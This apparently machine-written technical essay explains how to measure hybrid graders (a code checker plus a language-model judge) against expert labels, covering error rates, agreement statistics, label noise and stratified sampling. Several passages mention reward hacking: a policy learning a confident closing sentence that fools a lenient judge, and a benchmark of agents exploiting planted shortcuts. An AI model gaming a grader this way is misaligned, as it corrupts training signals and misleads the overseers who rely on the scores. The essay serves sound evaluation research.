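# Measuring the reliability of hybrid graders, part by part, against expert judgment

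## What a hybrid grader is and what counts as an error

A hybrid grader scores the outputs of AI models by combining a program, which checks whatever it can compute, with a language model, which judges the rest. Developers use such graders to evaluate and train models. A grading error distorts a measurement in evaluation, but it does more damage in training, because the training algorithm shifts the model towards whatever scored well, even when the score was wrong.

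Training of this kind first spread in mathematics and programming, where a program can grade most outputs using a known answer or a suite of tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes its later extension to work that no program can grade alone, such as medical or legal advice. For this work, a language model grades each output against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) calls such domains "semi-verifiable". In a narrower sense, which fits hybrid graders better, a semi-verifiable task is one where a program can check some parts but not all.

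### One task and two instruments

Suppose an agent (a language model that runs code and works through many steps by itself) receives the records of 1,000 patients, some of whom took a new blood-pressure drug. It must estimate the drug's effect and write a paragraph interpreting the estimate. A statistician separately estimates that the drug lowers blood pressure by 4.2 mmHg, and this figure is the reference answer.

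The checker is the deterministic part of the grader. Here it finds the number in the agent's answer and checks whether it is within a set tolerance of 4.2. *ESL-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about synthetic health records, requires the answer to be within 0.01 or 1% of the reference, whichever margin is wider. An answer of 4.1 would fail because it is off by 2.4%. *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) scored a real data-analysis agent with a 2% tolerance in a strict first pass and 3% in a lenient second one, so 4.1 would fail the first and pass the second. No tolerance is right for every task. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which asks agents to reproduce astrophysics results, takes its tolerances from the researchers who wrote the original papers, who are well placed to know how much two sound analyses can differ.

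The judge is the language model that decides whether a paragraph meets each criterion in the rubric. In Plesner and colleagues' scheme, each verdict is 1 or 0, each criterion has a weight, and the score is the weighted sum of the verdicts divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for stating the effect with its uncertainty and 2 for noting that the treated patients were younger, and subtracts 2 for claiming that the data prove the drug caused the fall. A paragraph that states the effect properly, omits the age difference and claims proof should get (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. If the judge misses the claim of proof, the paragraph gets 0.6. A missed detection on a criterion with a negative weight therefore makes the grader more lenient, which is easy to get backwards when reading a table of a judge's errors.

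*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds on the idea that failing a check is evidence that a solution is wrong, while passing shows only that the available checks found no fault. For example, an agent can reach 4.2 by ignoring the age gap and making a second mistake that happens to cancel the first. A failure is good evidence when the check is a well-specified constraint, but weaker evidence when the checker has to recognise an answer in free text. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied graders for mathematics and found programs rejecting correct answers because of their form. For instance, a program can reject "180 minutes" when the key has "3 hours".

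### Three ways to combine the parts

Huang and colleagues used a cascade, in which the judge reviews only the answers that the checker rejects, so either part can accept an answer. This is meant to recover correct answers that the checker failed to recognise. In their tests, the cascade recovered about 3 more of every 100 correct answers than the checker alone, and over 98% of its acceptances were right. For the drug task, a cascade is a sensible way to grade the estimate, because both parts examine the same thing. It would be a poor way to combine the grades for the estimate and the paragraph, because a response with a correct estimate would pass however bad its paragraph was.

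For that a designer needs something closer to a conjunction, which accepts only if checker and judge both accept. Li and colleagues come near it. A response that fails the program's check scores zero, and for the others the judge's rubric score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, becomes the final score. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), a method for building agent tasks, has the strict form for written deliverables: it multiplies the 0-or-1 verdicts on all criteria, so one failure sinks the whole task. (The pass rates it reports come from tasks that code alone graded, so they do not test the judge.)

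In a weighted sum, a high score on one part can offset a low score on the other. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a test of phone assistants, combines a rule-based score and a judge's score this way, with weights that sum to 1. The judge's weight grows with the share of a task's requirements that depend on the user's preferences.

The table shows each method's result for every pair of verdicts. The last column uses weights of 0.6 for the checker and 0.4 for the judge.

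| Checker | Judge | Cascade | Conjunction | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | accept | accept | 1.0 |
| accepts | rejects | accept (judge never consulted) | reject | 0.6 |
| rejects | accepts | accept | reject | 0.4 |
| rejects | rejects | reject | reject | 0.0 |

A weighted sum needs a pass mark before any result can count as a false acceptance, and the choice of pass mark determines how the parts combine. At 0.7, the sum in the table accepts only when both parts do, as in a conjunction. At 0.3, either part can accept, as in a cascade. At 0.5, the checker alone decides. Training on the raw score avoids the need for a pass mark, but an agent with a wrong estimate and a good paragraph still receives 0.4.

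Designers can also nest these methods, for instance by grading the estimate with a cascade and combining that result with the paragraph's grade in a conjunction. The error rate of the whole grader depends on the error rates of its parts and on how often both parts err on the same output.

### Counting errors

Errors are counted against a standard, usually the expert label, which is the verdict of a qualified human, although experts disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. The designer must also decide what the label covers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, point out that the meaning of "correct" is a choice, so if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer from flawed steps counts as a false positive. The agent whose two mistakes cancelled out is correct if the label covers the number but wrong if it covers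 the analysis, so the same grader would have different error rates under the two labels.

Take 1,000 outputs on the drug task from a weak agent, with one expert verdict on each output as a whole.

| Expert label | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts, here 95/950, or 10%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, here 5/50, also 10%. Recall is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, which is 1 − FNR, or 90%. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 45/140, or 32%.

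So this grader, wrong on only a tenth of the correct outputs and a tenth of the wrong ones, is wrong in two thirds of its acceptances. The cause is the solve rate, the share of the agent's outputs that are truly correct, which is 5% here. Give the same grader 1,000 outputs from an agent with a solve rate of 50%. It accepts 450 of the 500 correct outputs and 50 of the 500 wrong ones, and its precision is 90%. In general, with solve rate s,

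precision = (s × recall) / (s × recall + (1 − s) × FPR).

A precision figure without the solve rate is therefore a poor guide to how the grader will do elsewhere. Plain agreement with the expert is no more reliable. The grader agrees with the expert on 900 of the 1,000 outputs in both cases, but a program that rejected everything would agree on 950 of the weak agent's outputs.

Youden's J corrects for that. It equals 1 − FPR − FNR, which is the same as recall minus FPR. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) explains that J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that carries no information and negative for one that misleads. The grader in the table has J = 0.8, and the program that rejects everything has J = 0. The formula does not include the solve rate, but the error rates can still change with the agent. For example, Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers had lower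 recall on the outputs of stronger models.

J is also limited, because it gives both error rates equal weight and so doesn't show which kind of error a grader makes. A grader with 80% recall and no false positives also has J = 0.8, and its precision is 100% at any solve rate above zero.

Zheng and Hsu provide real counts for a task similar to the first half of the drug task. They ran their agent on 153 data-analysis questions with numerical answers, and a human reviewer found 72 of its answers correct. The strict checker accepted 62 of those 72 and none of the 81 wrong ones, for a recall of 86%. When a language model reviewed the checker's rejections, the cascade accepted 70 of the 72 and still none of the wrong ones, which raised J from 0.86 to 0.97. The reviewer worked alone and could see the automated grades, but this is probably a small weakness when the question is whether two numbers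 match. The larger limit is that the questions had no written interpretation to grade, so the nearly perfect J for the estimate doesn't show how well the cascade would grade the paragraph in the drug task.

### Shares of what?

Published error rates are calculated with different denominators, often under the same name. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models. For GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, they report 82.9% agreement, a false-positive rate of 10.3% and a false-negative rate of 6.8%. For every judge in the comparison, the three figures add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all the criteria the judge marked. The FPR as defined above is higher, by an amount that depends on the share of criteria the panel found unmet. If the panel found 40% unmet, GPT-4o-mini wrongly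 credited about 26% of those, and if it found 20% unmet, about half.

Gupta and Joshi define the two rates as shares of the wrong and of the correct outputs, respectively, but then quote the 10.3% and 6.8% without converting them. They also cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct. This figure uses a third denominator, the rejected answers, and it also changes with the solve rate. In the table above, 5 of the 860 rejected outputs (0.6%) were correct. For the stronger agent, with the same FNR, it would be 50 of 500 (10%). *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks another quantity during training, the "overclaim fraction", which is based on criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied and a stronger judge rejects. It rises when the training judge becomes more lenient, but it can also rise because the outputs satisfy fewer criteria.

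The unit being counted also varies. Mahmoud and colleagues count verdicts on single criteria, while the table for the drug task gives counts of whole outputs, each of which may have a dozen verdicts. If a paper reports its four raw counts and names the unit, readers can calculate any of these figures.

### What changes when a model trains on the scores

In each step of reinforcement learning against a grader, the model being trained (the policy) samples a group of outputs for one task, such as eight analyses of the drug data, and the grader scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the output's advantage. It then updates the model's parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization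 (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which many of the studies of grader errors use. If the grader accepts two of the eight analyses (score 1) and rejects the rest (score 0), the average is 0.25, each accepted analysis has an advantage of about +1.7, and each rejected one has about −0.6. A false positive gets the same +1.7 as a correct analysis that the grader accepts. If all eight receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

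Suppose the weak agent is now a policy in training. The grader is nine times as likely to accept a correct analysis as a wrong one, so correct analyses earn more reward on average, even though about two thirds of the analyses it accepts are wrong. This grader therefore looks good when measured by J, although its precision makes it look useless.

Which of them is the better guide depends on what the 95 falsely accepted analyses have in common, which neither measures. If their mistakes are scattered, the policy gains little reward from repeating any one of them. But if the judge accepts all 95 because they end with the same confident sentence, the policy can learn to write that sentence every time. The FPR at the start is 10% in both cases. Plesner and colleagues conclude something similar from experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards in code generation: aggregate error rates alone do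 not characterise the learning signal.

Anyone who wants to rely on a hybrid grader therefore needs to know how reliable each part and the whole grader are when measured against expert judgment, and which errors matter once a model is trained to score well on it.

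## Expert judgment as the standard

Experts make mistakes, and their mistakes affect the grader's measured error rates. Two statisticians who apply the same tolerance will almost always agree on whether 4.1 matches 4.2, but they are more likely to disagree about whether a paragraph states the effect "with its uncertainty". Expert labels are therefore least reliable for the part of the output that the judge grades.

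### How experts label outputs

Labelling starts with a written rule for what "correct" means, either a right final answer or a right answer with valid reasoning. For a hybrid grader, it makes sense to collect both of these labels, along with a verdict on each rubric criterion, because the final-answer label can be used to test the checker and the criterion verdicts to test the judge.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives a good example of the rest of the procedure. Three senior physicians judged a model's answers to 159 items, criterion by criterion. They had not helped write the rubrics and could not see each other's verdicts or the automated grader's. The researchers then scored each physician against the verdict of the other two, with a fourth physician adjudicating where those two disagreed.

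Blind review matters because a reviewer who sees the grader's verdict may be swayed by it, which makes the grader look better than it is. Hiding which model produced an output is harder. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, removed model names from the filenames that experts saw, but Grok's outputs sometimes mentioned Grok by name.

Double labelling is easy to skip when labels are expensive. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written answers to health questions, checked a classifier against 100 human-labelled statements. One coder labelled 60 and another the remaining 40, so the labels can't show how often the two would have disagreed.

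Experts can also discuss their disagreements instead of sending them to an adjudicator. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each group of three proposals alone, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. Because discussion makes a pair's labels depend on each other, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the members of the other pair. Agreement on which of two proposals was better rose from 53% for all first-round preferences to 68% for revised preferences that the researcher held with strong confidence, though the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all confidence levels afterwards, about the level expected by chance.

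Filtering by confidence gives cleaner labels, but it probably keeps the easier cases, so a grader's agreement with those labels may overstate how well it does on the cases that were filtered out.

### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose a strong agent produces 1,000 drug analyses and the expert passes 900 of them. A grader that accepts everything agrees with the expert 90% of the time but catches none of the 100 bad analyses.

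Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from two raters who pass outputs at random, each at their own usual rate, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the grader that accepts everything, p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0.

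Macro-F1 instead gives the rare verdict as much weight as the common one. For each verdict, such as "accept",

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the outputs to which both raters gave that verdict, FP those to which only the grader gave it, and FN those to which only the expert did. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "accept" and the F1 for "reject". The grader that accepts everything scores 0.95 on the first and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.47.

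The three graders below all agree with the expert on 900 of 1,000 outputs.

| Grader | Outputs the expert passed | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 | 90% | 0 | 0.47 |
| Accepts 860 of the 900 good outputs and 60 of the 100 bad ones | 900 | 90% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Accepts 450 of the 500 good outputs and 50 of the 500 bad ones | 500 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 |

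The same thing happens with real data. *Does the Citation Matter?* compared a program's ratings of health website quality with human coding of 29 pages. The program agreed with the coders on 86% of pages for one criterion and 76% for another, yet kappa was only 0.26 for the first and 0.50 for the second. Most pages met the first criterion, and its agreement rate and kappa imply that chance alone would have produced about 81% agreement. In *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a judge matched 152 expert annotations 91.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. Chance agreement was only about 53%, so the high raw figure is much stronger evidence that the judge agrees with experts.

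Kappa and macro-F1 still depend on the solve rate. The drug-task grader with a 10% FPR and a 10% FNR has a kappa of 0.80 and a macro-F1 of 0.90 when half the outputs are correct. On the weak agent's outputs, only 5% of which are correct, the same error rates give a kappa of 0.43 and a macro-F1 of 0.71. Youden's J is 0.8 in both cases.

### How far experts agree with each other and with graders

For GDPval, experts in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's on 220 tasks. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. A verdict counts as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the absolute difference between them. Patwardhan and colleagues found 70.8% agreement between experts and 65.7% between an expert and their automated grader, which was based on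 GPT-5. Calling every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so both figures are closer to guesswork than they look. The averages also leave out 12 tasks that the grader could not grade reliably, in some cases because it had no internet access.

The gap is wider in TASTE. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher labeled a proposal as preferred, was strongly confident in that choice after discussion, and scored the two at least 2 points apart on a 5-point scale. Using 85 of the pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers' scores agreed with these labels 77% of the time. That estimate combines scores from researchers who may each have read only one of the two proposals. Agreement was 83% when one other researcher had scored both, but Baig and colleagues could check only 50 pairs that way. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels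 60% of the time, plus or minus roughly 10 points, and the other models scored close to chance.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers who produced the labels spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. More time would probably have reduced the 17% of disagreements in the recorded discussions that arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. But it would not have prevented many of the 23% that came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

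Medical benchmarks usually measure agreement on single criteria. For *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 responses, using 34 shared criteria. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against these verdicts, and *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample of 3,000. The same macro-F1 can result from different error rates. The drug-task grader also scores 0.709 on the weak agent's outputs, where both error rates are 10%. If met and unmet criteria were equally common and the two error rates were equal, that score would mean error rates of 29%.

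The choice of experts also affects the result. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared one judge with two independent groups of physicians on the same 82,500 decisions. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other.

A grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, although researchers often treat the human-to-human figure as a ceiling. Suppose every GDPval comparison had a right answer, there were no ties, and each expert was right with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 70.8% agreement implies that each is right about 82% of the time. A perfect grader would then agree with a single expert about 82% of the time, well above 70.8%. On the same assumptions, a grader with 65.7% agreement is right about 74% of the time, so the 5-point gap in agreement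 corresponds to an 8-point gap in accuracy. If experts share a bias, for example towards polished formatting, they will agree more often without being right more often.

The human score is more useful as a reference point when it includes the spread among experts. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* treats the grader as acceptable if its macro-F1 is no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the physicians' average. The second condition is flawed because a smaller validation set widens the interval, which makes a mediocre grader easier to accept.

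### What label errors do to a measured rate

Suppose the grader being measured is perfect, while the experts pass every correct output but also 3% of the wrong ones. Of the weak agent's 1,000 outputs, 50 are correct and 950 are wrong. The experts pass the 50 and, on average, 28.5 of the wrong ones. The grader correctly rejects those 28.5, but they count as false negatives because the experts labelled them correct. The grader's apparent FNR is therefore 28.5/78.5, or 36%.

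More generally, let s be the solve rate, a the share of bad outputs that experts wrongly pass, and f the grader's true FNR. If the grader has no false positives, it rejects s × f of the outputs by mistake and (1 − s) × a that the experts should have failed. Therefore

apparent FNR = (s × f + (1 − s) × a) / (s + (1 − s) × a).

Experts can also fail good outputs. Ma and colleagues note that a customer's question may have several valid replies while the service log holds only one, so a label based on the log marks the others wrong. A perfect grader would accept those replies and appear to produce false positives. If a share s of outputs are good, and experts wrongly fail a share b of those but make no other mistakes, a perfect grader's apparent false positive rate is s × b / (1 − s + s × b).

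The table sets both a and b to 3%, with only one kind of label error present in each column.

| Solve rate | Apparent FNR of a perfect grader | Apparent FNR when the true FNR is 10% | Apparent FPR of a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 43% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 13% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 0.7% | 11% | 11% |

Small label errors distort results most when they add outputs to a rare class. On hard tasks, where few outputs are correct, an apparent FNR of 30% or 40% may reflect the experts' errors more than the grader's. The remedy is to have a new expert review the disputed outputs, mixed with undisputed ones and without seeing the earlier verdicts. The undisputed outputs are needed because reviewing only the disputes can correct labels in the grader's favour but cannot find mistakes that the original expert and the grader share.

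*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. It scored the same model verdicts on 327 proposals against two sets of labels, one derived from the machine-learning conference ICLR and one from experts who judged only the proposals. The models' average FPR, the rate at which they approved unsound proposals, was 65.3% with the conference labels and 64.8% with the expert ones. Their average FNR, the rate at which they rejected sound proposals, fell from 16.5% to 8.8%. The finding that models approve too many unsound proposals therefore holds under either set, but the estimate of how many sound ones they reject depends heavily on whose labels are used.

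When the error rates of a rater are known, the calculation also works in reverse. *Does the Citation Matter?* used a classifier to estimate how many statements in Google's answers had support from the sources they cited. The classifier passed 47.1% of the statements. In the human-labelled sample it had passed 51 of 67 supported statements (76.1%) and 3 of 33 unsupported ones (9.1%). The Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from medical screening, is

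corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR),

which gives 56.7%. The denominator is Youden's J, so the correction becomes unstable as the rater approaches guesswork. Even here, the 95% interval grew from 46–48% to 45–69%, because the error rates came from only 100 labels. The same formula recovers the weak agent's solve rate from the flawed expert labels: (7.85% − 3%) / (100% − 3%) = 5%.

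### Panels of models in place of experts

Because expert time is expensive, many researchers measure a judge against several stronger models instead. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They first compared each model with human graders on medical and scientific criteria, and each reached a macro-F1 between 0.79 and 0.81. They say this is within the range of human agreement reported for HealthBench and PRBench, and they call the panel a stronger reference, not ground truth.

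Figures like these show how often a panel errs, but a measurement also depends on whether the panel errs on the same outputs as the grader. In the earlier example, the grader accepts 95 of the weak agent's 950 wrong outputs. Suppose a panel labels every correct output correctly but wrongly passes 57 of the 950, or 6%. If its mistakes are independent of the grader's, about 6 of the 57 will be among the grader's 95, and the measured FPR will stay at 10%. If 50 of the 57 are among the 95, the panel will count only 45 false positives among the 893 outputs it considers wrong. The measured FPR will then fall to 5%, and measured precision will rise from 32% to 68%, although the grader is the same.

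Language-model graders are likely to share mistakes. According to UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, studies have found that they favour outputs from their own model family, longer outputs and particular styles. GDPval's grader, for instance, agreed less well with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models. A panel of models from several developers reduces the family bias, but not a preference for length that all the models share.

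Mahmoud and colleagues also found that a weak judge and a strong one made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Both gave credit for criteria that an output met only in part, for content that it implied but did not state, and for material that was merely on the right topic. This suggests that the mistakes come from the difficulty of grading against rubrics and not from one model's weaknesses, so the panel probably makes some of them too. Their data cannot show how many, because they analysed only the mistakes that all three panel members caught. A panel that grades with the same rubric as the judge also cannot detect a fault that the rubric leaves out.

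A panel is defensible for ranking several judges on the same outputs, provided that none of them judges much more like the panel than the others do. It is also defensible for estimating error rates once experts have checked it on outputs of the same kind. It is a poor substitute for experts where models cannot yet do the task. On TASTE, a majority vote of three judges as good as Fable 5, with fully independent errors, would reach only 65%, compared with the researchers' 77%.

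If a panel is used, experts should label some of the outputs that both the judge and the panel accept, because comparing the judge with the panel cannot reveal false positives they share.

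## Estimating error rates from a limited number of expert labels

GDPval's experts needed more than an hour for each comparison, so a developer with 10,000 outputs to grade may be able to collect only a few hundred expert labels. The estimate of the grader's error rate depends on which outputs the experts label and how much weight each label gets.

### Sampling from four cells

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 estimates on tasks like the drug task, and the developer runs both the checker and the judge on every estimate to decide whether it is right. In a cascade this takes extra judge calls, because the judge would normally grade only the estimates the checker rejects. The developer sorts the estimates into four cells by their two verdicts and draws a random sample of 100 from each. Experts then label the 400 sampled estimates in shuffled order, so that they cannot guess the grader's verdicts.

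| Checker | Judge | Outputs | Correct among 100 labelled | Estimated correct | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | 4,200 | 98 | 4,116 | 84 |
| accepts | rejects | 300 | 70 | 210 | 90 |
| rejects | accepts | 900 | 55 | 495 | 405 |
| rejects | rejects | 4,600 | 4 | 184 | 4,416 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 227 | 5,005 | 4,995 |

The last two columns apply each sample's share of correct outputs to its whole cell. The checker wrongly accepts 84 + 90 = 174 of the 4,995 wrong outputs, an FPR of 3.5%, and wrongly rejects 495 + 184 = 679 of the 5,005 correct ones, an FNR of 13.6%. The judge's rates are 9.8% and 7.9%. (The same table shows how often both parts err together, which matters for the error of the whole grader.)

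Pooling the 400 labels without weights gives very different figures, because half of the labels come from the 12% of outputs on which the two parts disagree. The checker accepted 32 of the 173 outputs that the experts found wrong and rejected 59 of the 227 that they found correct, so its FPR would appear to be 18.5% and its FNR 26.0%.

Equal quotas are common in practice. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a sample with a quota of 7 responses for each combination of setting, method and judge verdict. One combination had 78 responses and another had nearly four times as many, but each supplied 7, so a label from the larger one should count nearly four times as much in any overall rate.

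If the checker grades the estimate and the judge grades the paragraph, the experts label the estimate and the paragraph separately. The sampling stays the same, but the developer counts the checker's errors using the estimate labels and the judge's errors using the paragraph labels.

### Why labels from some of the cells are not enough

Developers can't get the error rates by labeling only accepted outputs or only disagreements. They may prefer these samples because accepted outputs earn reward and one part must be wrong in each disagreement. Medical researchers call the problem caused by such selective labeling verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so researchers have little information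 on how many men below it have cancer.

This table shows what the developer would conclude from different sets of labels on the same 10,000 outputs. The labels are weighted correctly in every row except the second.

| Outputs that experts label | Checker FPR | Checker FNR | Judge FPR | Judge FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four cells | 3.5% | 13.6% | 9.8% | 7.9% |
| All four cells, without weights | 18.5% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 32.6% |
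| Only those that at least one part accepts | 30.1% | 10.3% | 84.5% | 4.4% |
| Only disagreements | 18.2% | 70.2% | 81.8% | 29.8% |

Leaving out the outputs that both parts reject removes 4,416 wrong outputs that both correctly rejected, so both FPRs look far too high. It also removes 184 correct outputs that both wrongly rejected, so both FNRs look too low. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern in medical studies where only patients who test positive receive the reference examination. Such a study overstates the test's recall and understates its ability to identify healthy people.

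The usual remedy in medicine is a method by Begg and Greenes, which uses the verified patients to estimate how many of the unverified ones have the disease. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends it to several screening tests at once, and with two tests the extended method amounts to the reweighting above. The method works only if some patients with each combination of results receive the reference examination. It is also fragile when the sample contains few false negatives, a problem named in the PSA paper's title. In the worked example, each correct output that the experts find among those both parts reject represents 46 others, so finding 5 instead of 4 would raise the checker's FNR from 13.6% to 14.4%.

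Labels on disagreements are enough to determine whether the checker or the judge is more accurate, because exactly one of them is right each time they disagree. The checker is right on about 615 of the 1,200 disagreements and the judge on 585, so the checker makes 30 fewer errors in total, however many errors they share where they agree. But these labels are not enough to estimate the totals, which are 853 for the checker and 883 for the judge here but could be several thousand each with the same labels.

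*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exploit a shortcut planted in a machine-learning task. Two language models judge whether the agent cheated in each run, and they agreed on 1,177 of 1,258 runs. The researchers then collected 31 blind human annotations, concentrating on difficult cases and especially on disputes between the judges. After they excluded unclear verdicts, each judge matched the human on 19 of 25 cases. Where the judges agreed with each other, they matched the human on 18 of 23. Prasad and colleagues call this a targeted audit of disagreements and say it is not an unbiased estimate of accuracy. They are right, because cases that a person picked for being hard can't be reweighted to represent all the runs. The 5 mismatches among the 23 agreements show that two judges can make the same mistake, but not how often that happened in the other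 agreements. Separate random samples from the 1,177 agreements and the 81 disagreements would have let the researchers estimate how often the judges were wrong in each group.

### How much a small sample leaves open

The experts found 2 wrong outputs among the 100 they labelled in the cell that both parts accept. The textbook interval for a proportion, the Wald interval, runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, which is impossible at the lower end. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the Wilson interval instead because the Wald interval is unreliable when errors are few. For an observed share p in a sample of n, the Wilson interval is

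[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 2 in 100 it runs from about 0.6% to 7%.

A grader that makes no errors in a sample can still have a nonzero error rate. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 expert-labeled cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, if the grader makes no errors in n cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 cases.

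These margins matter most in a large cell. The 4,200 outputs that both parts accept could include from 23 to 294 wrong ones. With the other cells held at their estimates, the checker's FPR could range from 2.3% to 7.4%. Errors in this cell are also especially important because a cascade, a conjunction and a weighted sum all give these outputs full marks.

The Wilson formula also treats each label as independent, which is wrong if many of the outputs are attempts at the same task. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated tests of eight equally good systems on 40 software repositories with 10 tasks each. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations, and treating each repository as a unit cut this to 3.5%. A developer who samples eight outputs per task should likewise calculate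 intervals by resampling whole tasks.

Another mistake is to check the interval after each new label and stop when it looks good. Ameur and colleagues simulated runs of 3,000 episodes, recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after each episode. The intervals all contained the true value in only 53.5% of runs. With confidence sequences, which are wider intervals designed for repeated checking, the figure was 99.5%. The simplest precaution is to fix the number of labels in advance.

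### Where to spend the labels

Equal quotas are rarely the best use of 400 labels, though they are easy to plan. Neyman allocation, a standard rule from survey sampling, gives each cell labels in proportion to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of its outputs that are correct. Larger cells get more labels, and so do cells with a more even mix of correct and incorrect outputs. The rule minimises the error in the estimated solve rate, but a different allocation is best for estimating an FPR or an FNR. The table gives the approximate 95% margin for each rate, in percentage points.

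| Both accept / checker only / judge only / neither | Checker FPR | Checker FNR | Judge FPR | Judge FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | ±2.3 | ±3.4 | ±2.6 | ±3.3 |
| 113 / 27 / 86 / 174 (Neyman) | ±2.3 | ±2.9 | ±2.6 | ±2.7 |
| 200 / 40 / 80 / 80 | ±1.8 | ±3.8 | ±2.3 | ±3.7 |

With equal quotas, about 94% of the variance in the checker's estimated FPR comes from the cell where both parts accept. A developer mainly worried about false positives should therefore move labels to that cell, though this makes the FNR estimates less precise.

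This conflicts with some advice on saving labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews where the judge predicts human ratings well, and finds the largest savings when such cases make up most of the evaluation. That is sound for estimating an average rating, but estimating a false-positive rate can require more reviews of those cases, because a large cell with a low error rate may still contain a large share of the false positives.

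Differences in cell size alone can justify unequal quotas. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) divided GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark into cells by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits to estimate its accuracy. With 200 labels, equal quotas gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Quotas proportional to cell size reduced it to 2.46, and Neyman allocation with the true rates known in advance reduced it only slightly further, to 2.41.

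In practice nobody knows the error rates in advance, so Ameur and colleagues estimate them from a random pilot sample and use the estimates to allocate the remaining labels. They also set a minimum labelling probability for every output. Without one, a cell with no errors in the pilot would get no further labels, because the formula gives it a weight of zero. The gains can be small. In their simulation with 20,000 episodes, a uniform random audit had 7.7% more variance than the ideal allocation, and their two-stage design had 7.6% more.

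### Reusing the error rates on new outputs

Once a developer has measured a judge's error rates, they can also correct its acceptance rate on outputs that no expert has seen. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of 10,000 new outputs. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Does the Citation Matter?* applied to its classifier, subtracts the FPR from the acceptance rate and divides by J. The corrected solve rate is (0.40 − 0.098)/0.823, or 37%.

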